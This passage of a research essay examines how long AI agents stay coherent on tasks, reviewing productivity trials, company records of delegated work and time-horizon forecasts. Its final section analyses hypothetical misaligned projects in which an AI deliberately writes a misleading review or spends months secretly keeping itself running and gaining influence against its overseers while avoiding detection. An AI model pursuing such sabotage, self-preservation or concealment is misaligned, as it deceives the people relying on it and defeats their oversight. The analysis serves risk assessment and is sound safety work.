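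The pilot experiment matters more. Astra kept to its purpose as it chose settings, ran the models, analysed the results and wrote them up, which is coherent by any reasonable definition. But it mistook a fault in its own setup for a fact about the world. On a longer project, it might have based its next experiment on this false finding, and then another on the results of that one. An agent that often does this will waste much of its effort whatever its goal is, and trying harder won't help. Frequent, clear feedback would expose such errors sooner, which may be part of why the same model does so well in a game.

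There is surprisingly little evidence that agents lose coherence. The best candidates are the unfinished freelance projects. According to a breakdown cited in a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of agents' failures on the Index involved work below professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed results. An agent that delivers three of the five earbud animations may have lost track of the request, but it may also have run out of time or failed to get the software to work, especially in the first round, which had a one-hour limit.

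Graders who see only the finished product can also easily miss a loss of coherence. An agent might spend two hours off task and still deliver a decent report, or follow its plan throughout and deliver a bad one. To tell whether the agent stayed coherent, graders have to read the record of what it did, as METR's researchers did when they compared failed runs by GPT-4 and o1.

An easier way to learn why work failed is to send it back with comments. An agent whose work was only untidy should fix it at once. One that lacked context should do well once it has the missing fact. One with poor judgement will probably fix the problem the reviewer named and make a similar mistake elsewhere, and one that has lost track of the project might answer one comment and undo its answer to another. However, Epoch's agents had a single attempt, and Brand and Burnham note that all three benchmarks they compare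 also allow only one set of instructions and one delivery. An agent would therefore get no credit for being able to correct all four problems in the discount-code change within a minute of hearing about them.

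## What field studies of programmers show

Programmers who work with agents comment on the results all day, so studies of programmers include the corrections that one-shot tests leave out. These studies measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Uplift differs from autonomy, which is how much an agent can do without help. If a programmer needs six hours for a job alone and three hours with an agent, the uplift is twofold, whether the agent wrote the whole program while she answered email or filled in single lines while she made every decision.

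Uplift also depends on what people would have done without AI. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and warns that they can differ a lot. Suppose a programmer spends one hour with an agent building a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours alone. She is 20 times faster on that task. But if the dashboard is worth about as much as two hours of her usual work, she would not have built it by hand, and the value of that hour has only doubled.

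### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomized trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR with 16 programmers. On average, the programmers had worked on the study's open-source projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, job by job, whether the programmer could use AI. Because the list came first, nobody could make AI look better by splitting one job into three afterwards. And because each programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result. The researchers measured the effect as:

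Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and the programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

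The unadjusted difference was 34%. Jobs were assigned at random, and those in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best.
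- The projects were large and complex, and programmers reported that AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had.

The programmers spent only 4% of their time waiting for the AI. The researchers call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test the explanations separately.

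The METR study was also too small to settle how AI affected programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as they do in medicine and economics. The 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more.

The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, and fewer than half had previously used the code editor Cursor, the main tool in the trial. The programmers also misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong. That error is more relevant today than the slowdown, because much of the evidence on uplift still comes from asking people. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, median estimates put the increase in the value of their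 work from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the gain is that large.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
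| Ten of them, in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones, in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

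Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her a quarter of her time, but if she keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that it saves her none.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers also had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably helped these programmers more than the estimates show.

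The published data support this to some extent. Across both groups, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was about 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted before the coin flip that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. For the programmer who seemed to gain the most, it was about 25%. So AI probably helped most on the tasks that people were most likely to hold back. If half of the programmers' work was missing, and the missing half resembled the best cases in the data, the overall saving would be around 20%. This is only a rough guess, because nobody can observe the missing tasks.

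The estimated saving was smaller for the new programmers, even though some of their projects were smaller and newer, where AI should help more if the explanations for the 2025 slowdown are right. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

### More code at one company

Observational studies avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI, but researchers then have to work out what would have happened without it.

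He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

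Ten months later, the average active programmer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each programmer's output before and after they started using it, and allowed for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a new user's output rose by 60% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.45. The cautious estimate for the company was 1.46. The true effect could be as large as the 2.09-fold increase if AI also caused the rise that everyone shared, for example through better automatic reviews.

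The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that programmers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. The smaller increase in older projects fits METR's 2025 result, which came from old, large projects.

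Reversals per programmer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose faster, so the company did not undo a larger share of its changes. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though a change that is hard to maintain can stay in place for years. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

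It is less clear that agents cause people to review less. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient after 669 programmers began working with agents, but reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analysed code from 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

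### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier, because many programmers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

They looked at three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task until they finish it. The table shows output after programmers adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

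| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A release may contain more than it used to, so the 30% could understate the gain. But app store data don't show a surge in useful software either. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, yet total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need more time to find the good ones.

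Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release. A formula that Kwa uses in a July 2026 note for METR (2026) shows how strong this effect can be:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here U is the uplift, β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as reviewing. A low σ means that more code helps little unless the other work increases too.

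Suppose a programmer used to spend half her time coding, and AI makes that half ten times faster. If σ is 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimate for a similar quantity in their model, her uplift is about 2.0. If AI wrote the code instantly, her uplift would rise only to about 2.5, so a very large improvement in the agent would show up as a modest one in her output.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision, based on data from 718 firms. This suggests that some of the extra reviewing is necessary because the code has more problems, so the bottleneck isn't entirely the reviewers' fault. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds of review for AI-written changes at their company, but it was unusually well prepared for AI.

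### Comparing two models on one task

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model.

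Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model alone. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't keep the jobs they most wanted AI for out of the study.

The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Its task is also clean, because a clock can measure how fast a script runs. METR has suggested that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation. The 1.8-fold gain might be smaller or larger on a project with vague aims. The pilot also doesn't show why Fable 5 did better. Fable 5 may have stayed on course for longer or suggested better optimisations in its first few minutes.

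### What productivity can reveal about coherence

Neither the 2025 slowdown nor the later gains show whether agents can keep a project coherent.

A project's maintainer might be able to fix a bug in 30 minutes by herself. If she instead spends 5 minutes describing it to an agent, 20 minutes waiting for a correct fix and 20 minutes reading the fix before she trusts it, the job takes 45 minutes. That is 50% longer, even though the agent did all of the work without losing track of it. A contractor new to the project might have needed five hours alone, so if he took the same 45 minutes with the agent, AI would have saved him 85% of his time. The agent is equally coherent in both cases, and the difference in uplift comes entirely from what the two people know.

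A team's review queue can hide an agent's coherence in the same way. If an agent finishes a three-day feature perfectly but nobody has time to review it until the following week, the team may not release any faster.

The programmers' deep knowledge made AI look less useful in the 2025 trial, but that probably wasn't the only reason, because the AI also had real faults. When METR had agents work alone on some of the same projects, none of their code was ready to merge.

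Conversely, an agent can produce a large uplift without being coherent if a human keeps correcting it. Imagine a programmer who finishes a 40-hour project in ten hours by giving an agent one small piece at a time. Every ten minutes the agent forgets what the project is for, and she reminds it. The uplift is fourfold, even though she has to keep the project on course herself. Autocomplete is the clearest real example. Demirer and colleagues found that it raised commits by about 40%, although a tool that only suggests the next few lines doesn't have to pursue any goal over time.

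The doubling at the company in He and colleagues' study doesn't require much coherence either. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, but programmers were opening nearly three pull requests per active day, and the median AI-written pull request since the target was announced changed 66 lines. A person could still have chosen each next step. Agents that stay coherent for an hour or two might be enough to produce the whole increase.

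Autonomous agents offer somewhat better evidence, because nobody guides them while they work. In Demirer and colleagues' data, adding them raised the gain in commits from about 140% to 180%. This shows that agents complete some work unattended, but not how long they can stay coherent, because a commit can be a very small change.

Uplift figures can't be converted into even a rough estimate of how long an AI would keep pursuing a misaligned project. The figures include the effects of waiting for colleagues to approve work and of having a programmer who reminds the AI of its purpose. An AI with a misaligned project would not wait for approval and would have no such programmer.

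### Measuring coherence in the field

A better study would vary how much people help. Researchers could take a set of week-long programming projects and randomly assign each to one of three conditions:

- The agent works alone.
- A person answers the agent's questions but doesn't volunteer anything.
- A person can step in and correct the agent at any time.

If agents finished 30% of the projects alone, 45% when they could ask questions and 85% when people could correct them, missing information would account for 15 percentage points and correction for another 40. The researchers would still have to read the corrections, because not all of them concern coherence. "Use the other chart style" states a preference, and "that test doesn't prove anything" corrects a mistake in judgement. "We were supposed to be repairing the login page" reminds the agent of a goal it has dropped. Counting these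 reminders would measure coherence much more directly than the time saved would.

Some of the necessary methods already exist. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds, to see how programmers spent their time. *METR's Notes* also describe Amy Deng's analysis of 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Deng used the transcripts to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains, but similar ones could show when people stepped in and why.

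The researchers should also compare the amount of human attention with the size of the job. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving people tasks of known or estimated length, such as building a simple JavaScript interpreter, which takes 80 hours, and timing them as they work with the latest agent. Its rough budget is $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI. If someone finishes the 80-hour job with one hour of attention, they had little time to keep reminding the agent what to do, so the agent must have kept much of the work coherent itself. If the same job takes 30 hours of attention, the person may have kept it coherent instead.

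The projects would have to last long enough for early mistakes to matter. Becker and colleagues asked programmers to keep each job under two hours or break it into smaller ones, which made the trial practical but left the programmers to connect the pieces. In a week-long project, researchers could change a requirement on the third day and see whether the agent updates its earlier work as well as the part it is writing. Every condition would use AI, so programmers would have less reason to refuse to take part or hold back their best tasks.

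## How often agents finish the work delegated to them inside AI companies

AI companies already have some of the data needed for such a study, because their researchers hand work to agents all day and the sessions leave records. OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of agents, both called *Research acceleration*, in September and November 2026.

### How OpenAI estimated success

For its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had an AI agent review past sessions and classify whether the coding agent had succeeded at what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

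Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are also likely to be messier than the rest, so the figures probably describe somewhat cleaner work than the researchers delegated.

The November report, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) give its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human intervention:

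| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finish more tasks when people help them. According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. So if agents finished 30 such tasks in 100 alone, they finished more than 30 others with help. Not all of those interventions will have concerned coherence, so their share doesn't measure how often agents lost track of the goal.

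In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 35% figure is for shorter tasks, of less than a day, but the agents worked without help on whatever researchers gave them, whether or not it was well defined.

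### What agents did well and badly

Success varied even more by type of work than by length. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

Monitoring can go on for days, but it may require little coherence. An agent that checks every ten minutes whether a run has crashed doesn't need to remember much about earlier checks. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, so an agent can fail at it by misunderstanding one component. The 54-point difference probably comes more from these demands than from how long agents can pursue a goal.

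Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained about low-quality output, or "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

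The researchers value the agents anyway. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about how much AI helped them, so these answers are weak evidence about how much work agents complete. The agents' running time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but this is also weak evidence because, as The Rundown AI notes, an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful.

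### Which tasks researchers hand over

People tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hide progress. Suppose that in March researchers delegate only routine three-hour tasks, and agents finish 60% of them. Agents would finish only 10% of open-ended three-hour tasks, so nobody delegates those. By October, agents finish 80% of the routine tasks and 40% of the open-ended ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is still 60%, although agents have become much better at both kinds. Grouping the tasks by length wouldn't reveal the improvement, because they all take a person three hours.

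OpenAI's September report contains signs of this shift. Over time, researchers delegated longer tasks and more high-level work, though high-level planning remained a very small part of what agents produced.

But researchers also learn what agents are bad at. Someone whose agent has failed three times to write serving code may start writing it herself, and the agent's success rate will rise even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assign. So the doubling from 23% to 46% could understate or overstate the agents' progress. OpenAI could check which by saving a few hundred requests from March, with the code as it was then, and giving them to each new model.

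Researchers also keep some tasks for themselves, so delegated work isn't a fair sample of research. A 46% success rate on delegated two-to-four-hour tasks doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of all the tasks that long in a researcher's week.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Ramez Naam is a futurist and science fiction writer who had already argued against a runaway improvement of AI by AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). After OpenAI's November report, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate the length of the research tasks that AI can do in practice. He compares two horizons, both at 80% success:

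Ratio = horizon predicted from benchmarks ÷ horizon on work inside the company

METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models well, so the top of the fraction comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. A newer model's METR horizon is estimated from its ECI score, using the rough relationship between the two in models that have both. The bottom of the fraction comes from data that OpenAI and Google have published about agents' work inside the companies.

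For matched models, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

Most of these quantities are inferred:

| Input | How it is known |
|---|---|
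| A model's ECI score | Measured on benchmarks |
| How ECI scores relate to METR horizons | Measured for earlier models, extrapolated for the newest |
| Predicted horizon of 26.7 hours | Inferred from the relationship above |
| OpenAI's success rates | Estimated from records of real work |
| Human time for each delegated task | Estimated |
| Internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes | Inferred from the companies' data |

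OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes looks surprisingly low for agents that finish almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but a rough check gives a similar answer. METR's formula needs only two points to fix a curve, and OpenAI's two groups of tasks supply them if we place each group at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
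| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon is so short because the curve is so flat, which also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had finished 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. OpenAI's results on short tasks would make the estimate more stable, but those tasks may be unusual too. Explaining a job to an agent takes a few minutes, so a researcher has little reason to delegate a five-minute job unless something about it is awkward.

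### Whether the gap is growing

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's data predict. He concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

In the rough figures above, the 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same period. So the gap seems to be growing at 50% success as well, but slowly enough that a change in what researchers delegate could explain it.

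The two horizons grew at such different rates because agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks, where their success rate almost tripled, than on shorter ones, where it doubled. This flattened the curve of success against task length and limited growth in the 80% horizon. A chart of 80% horizons would therefore largely leave out the gains that matter most for long projects.

### Objections to the comparison

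Naam's essay lists three objections: ECI may not be the best index, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

The choice of index matters most for the larger ratios. A 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as an 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 107 to 160 hours, or three to four work weeks. The figure reported from METR's own November update is about one work week. The conversion from ECI therefore seems to overestimate the horizons, and the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high. The ratio of 33 is more plausible. If the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon should be around 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

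Anthropic's lead could also explain part of the larger ratios. They compare the best models available on 1 September, which may not have been OpenAI's or Google's, with what agents did at those two companies. The lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's agents with predictions for the same models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether agents do better on real work at Anthropic, and Naam criticises the company for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

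Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every task length. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug that makes a new method perform badly when there is no bug and the method is just bad. METR removes or repairs such tasks when it finds them, but nobody does this for a researcher's daily requests. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have finished 51% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and 39% of the feasible longer ones, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would rise to about 44 minutes, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to around 12-fold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a substantial part of the gap, but it would take a great many of them to explain all of it.

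A difference in how hours are counted could explain more of the 33-fold gap than any of the objections in the essay. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need. In METR's small set of its own software tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task estimated at 12 minutes there would count as one to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. This is speculative, because METR's set was tiny and an AI's guess at how long "a human" would take may not assume an experienced employee.

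The charts are not exactly wrong, because METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and a factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam credits METR with recognising that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. His criticism applies more strongly to forecasters who take a week-long benchmark horizon to mean that AI can take over a week of any researcher's work.

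### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind this estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

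The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that the graph could instead show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, with progress otherwise running at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This matters for forecasts because a jump caused by one unusually large model would not recur every few months.

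METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. But there was no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

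Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

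By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for the company's latest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research and development. It did find that some components were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

### Why both findings can hold

Naam's ratios describe how well agents do real work, while METR's estimate for Anthropic describes how fast models are improving on well-specified tasks. The rate of improvement on those tasks can double while agents still perform poorly on real work. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

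If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, though, it must be helping with AI research, which is messy. How could agents with an internal 80% horizon of a few minutes make research much faster?

Delegating a task can save time even if the agent's success rate is below 80%. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task that she can describe in 10 minutes, and whose result she can check in 20. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and she does the task herself whenever it fails, she spends about 2 hours and 7 minutes on average, which saves 29% of her time. She saves more if the failed attempts contain something useful or if a short hint is enough to fix them. The saving depends on recognising failures quickly, so it will be smaller for work such as research design, where a bad result can look fine for weeks.

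Anthropic's figures also count work in which people stay involved. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by the time a person would need to do it. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on delegated tasks and excludes those where someone stepped in. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

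As with the programmers' uplift, that kind of arrangement can speed up a company a great deal while requiring only moderate coherence from each agent. The acceleration METR found could come from thousands of such tasks, each lasting a few hours, or from agents that stay coherent for days. The evidence that might distinguish the two is largely in the part that Anthropic redacted or in records that no company has published.

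## Why benchmarks may overstate the coherence of a misaligned agent

The companies' records don't establish how long an agent can stay coherent on ordinary assignments. The amount of coherence a misaligned project would need varies widely, as two invented examples show. In one, someone asks an AI to review the evidence on a question, and the AI spends an afternoon writing a review that it knows will mislead the reader. In the other, an AI tries for months to keep itself running and gain influence, against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

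### What the two projects would demand

To sabotage the review, the AI has to stick to one goal for a few hours and make the result look competent. It can reread the draft as often as it likes before submitting it, and the project ends once the reader accepts the review.

The longer project has no such end point. The AI would have to judge whether the people it deals with trust it or are testing it. It would have to adapt when they change their rules, their software or the model itself. It would also have to do its assigned work well enough that nobody replaces it. No context window holds months of work, so the AI would need to keep records, which someone could find.

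The table scores both projects on METR's 16 messiness factors.

| Group of factors | Spoiling a review | Gaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear success | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Irreversible mistakes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Limited resources | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Changing surroundings | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other actors | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Missing information | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Real origin | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
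| Changes to the agent | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **14** |

The review gets its four points because a person decides whether to accept it, the AI can't take it back afterwards, the reader may look for faults, and the assignment is real. Both scores are judgement calls, and another scorer might move either total by two or three points, but the gap between them would remain. A score of 4 is close to the average for METR's longer tasks in 2025, while 14 is far above their highest score, 8.

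Benchmark tasks and misaligned projects also differ in how many chances the agent gets. An agent that fails half its attempts at a coding problem can try again, and four independent attempts give it a 94% chance of at least one success. People who discovered a misaligned project would probably shut the agent down or watch it much more closely, so a second attempt would be harder than the first. If the agent has a 2% chance each day of making a mistake that gives its project away, it has a 98% chance of getting through a one-day project undetected, but only about a 9% chance of getting through a 120-day project.

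### The argument in three premises

The case that benchmarks overstate a misaligned agent's coherence can be put like this:

1. A large misaligned project is messy. It has no score, it has opponents, its mistakes are often irreversible, and it allows few retries.
2. Agents lose more on messy work than the length of the task predicts.
3. The loss carries over to ends that an agent pursues for itself.

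If all three are true, a time horizon measured on clean tasks overstates the coherence that an agent could bring to such a project.

The first premise is hard to dispute for the months-long project, but it applies only to large projects. Some harmful projects are short and clean. Spoiling a review takes an afternoon, and deleting a set of files takes even less time and has a result that a program can check. METR's time horizons apply to such projects about as well as to ordinary tasks, and the best agents passed a four-hour horizon long ago.

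Small projects can also add up. An AI that spoiled one review in each of a thousand separate sessions might do a lot of damage without following a plan for more than an afternoon. It wouldn't have to remember the other sessions, as long as it had the same harmful tendency in each. Each attempt would leave work that someone could later check, so the AI couldn't retry without risk, but this approach needs far less coherence than a single project of the same total size.

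Several kinds of evidence support the second premise. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, strong agents in simulated apps followed requests they should have refused, and the best models couldn't meet an employee's standard at Epoch. Training also gives a reason to expect larger losses on misaligned projects than on messy work in general. Developers can reward a model for running a business well, but they don't set out to train it to gain influence secretly, and they would penalise any attempt they noticed, so the skill would have to carry over from legitimate work. Quite a lot might carry over, since learning to manage a budget, negotiate and recover from setbacks helps with almost any long project.

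Most of the reported failures on messy work look like poor judgement or missing context, and few look like an agent losing track of its goal. This weakens the premise. An AI with poor judgement would probably fail at gaining influence too, so the argument still works as a claim about whether such an attempt would succeed, but it works less well as a claim about coherence. If developers found a way to train better judgement, much of the drop in performance on messy work could disappear without agents becoming any more coherent.

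### How much time a gap would buy

Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws a different lesson from METR's finding that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. AI seems to be on track to handle messy tasks as well, only later. If the gap is a constant factor, the delay is easy to work out:

Delay = D × log₂ R

Naam put the horizon of OpenAI's agents on clean tasks at 33 times their horizon on messy work. A 33-fold increase takes about five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's recent doubling time, the messy horizon will reach the present clean horizon in about 18 months.

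The delay depends only weakly on the exact ratio. Google's ratio of 41 gives a delay of 19 months. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, the ratio would fall to about 12 and the delay to 13 months. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would change the delay by about four months in either direction. If misaligned projects are ten times harder for agents than the research OpenAI's staff delegate, the delay grows by only 12 months.

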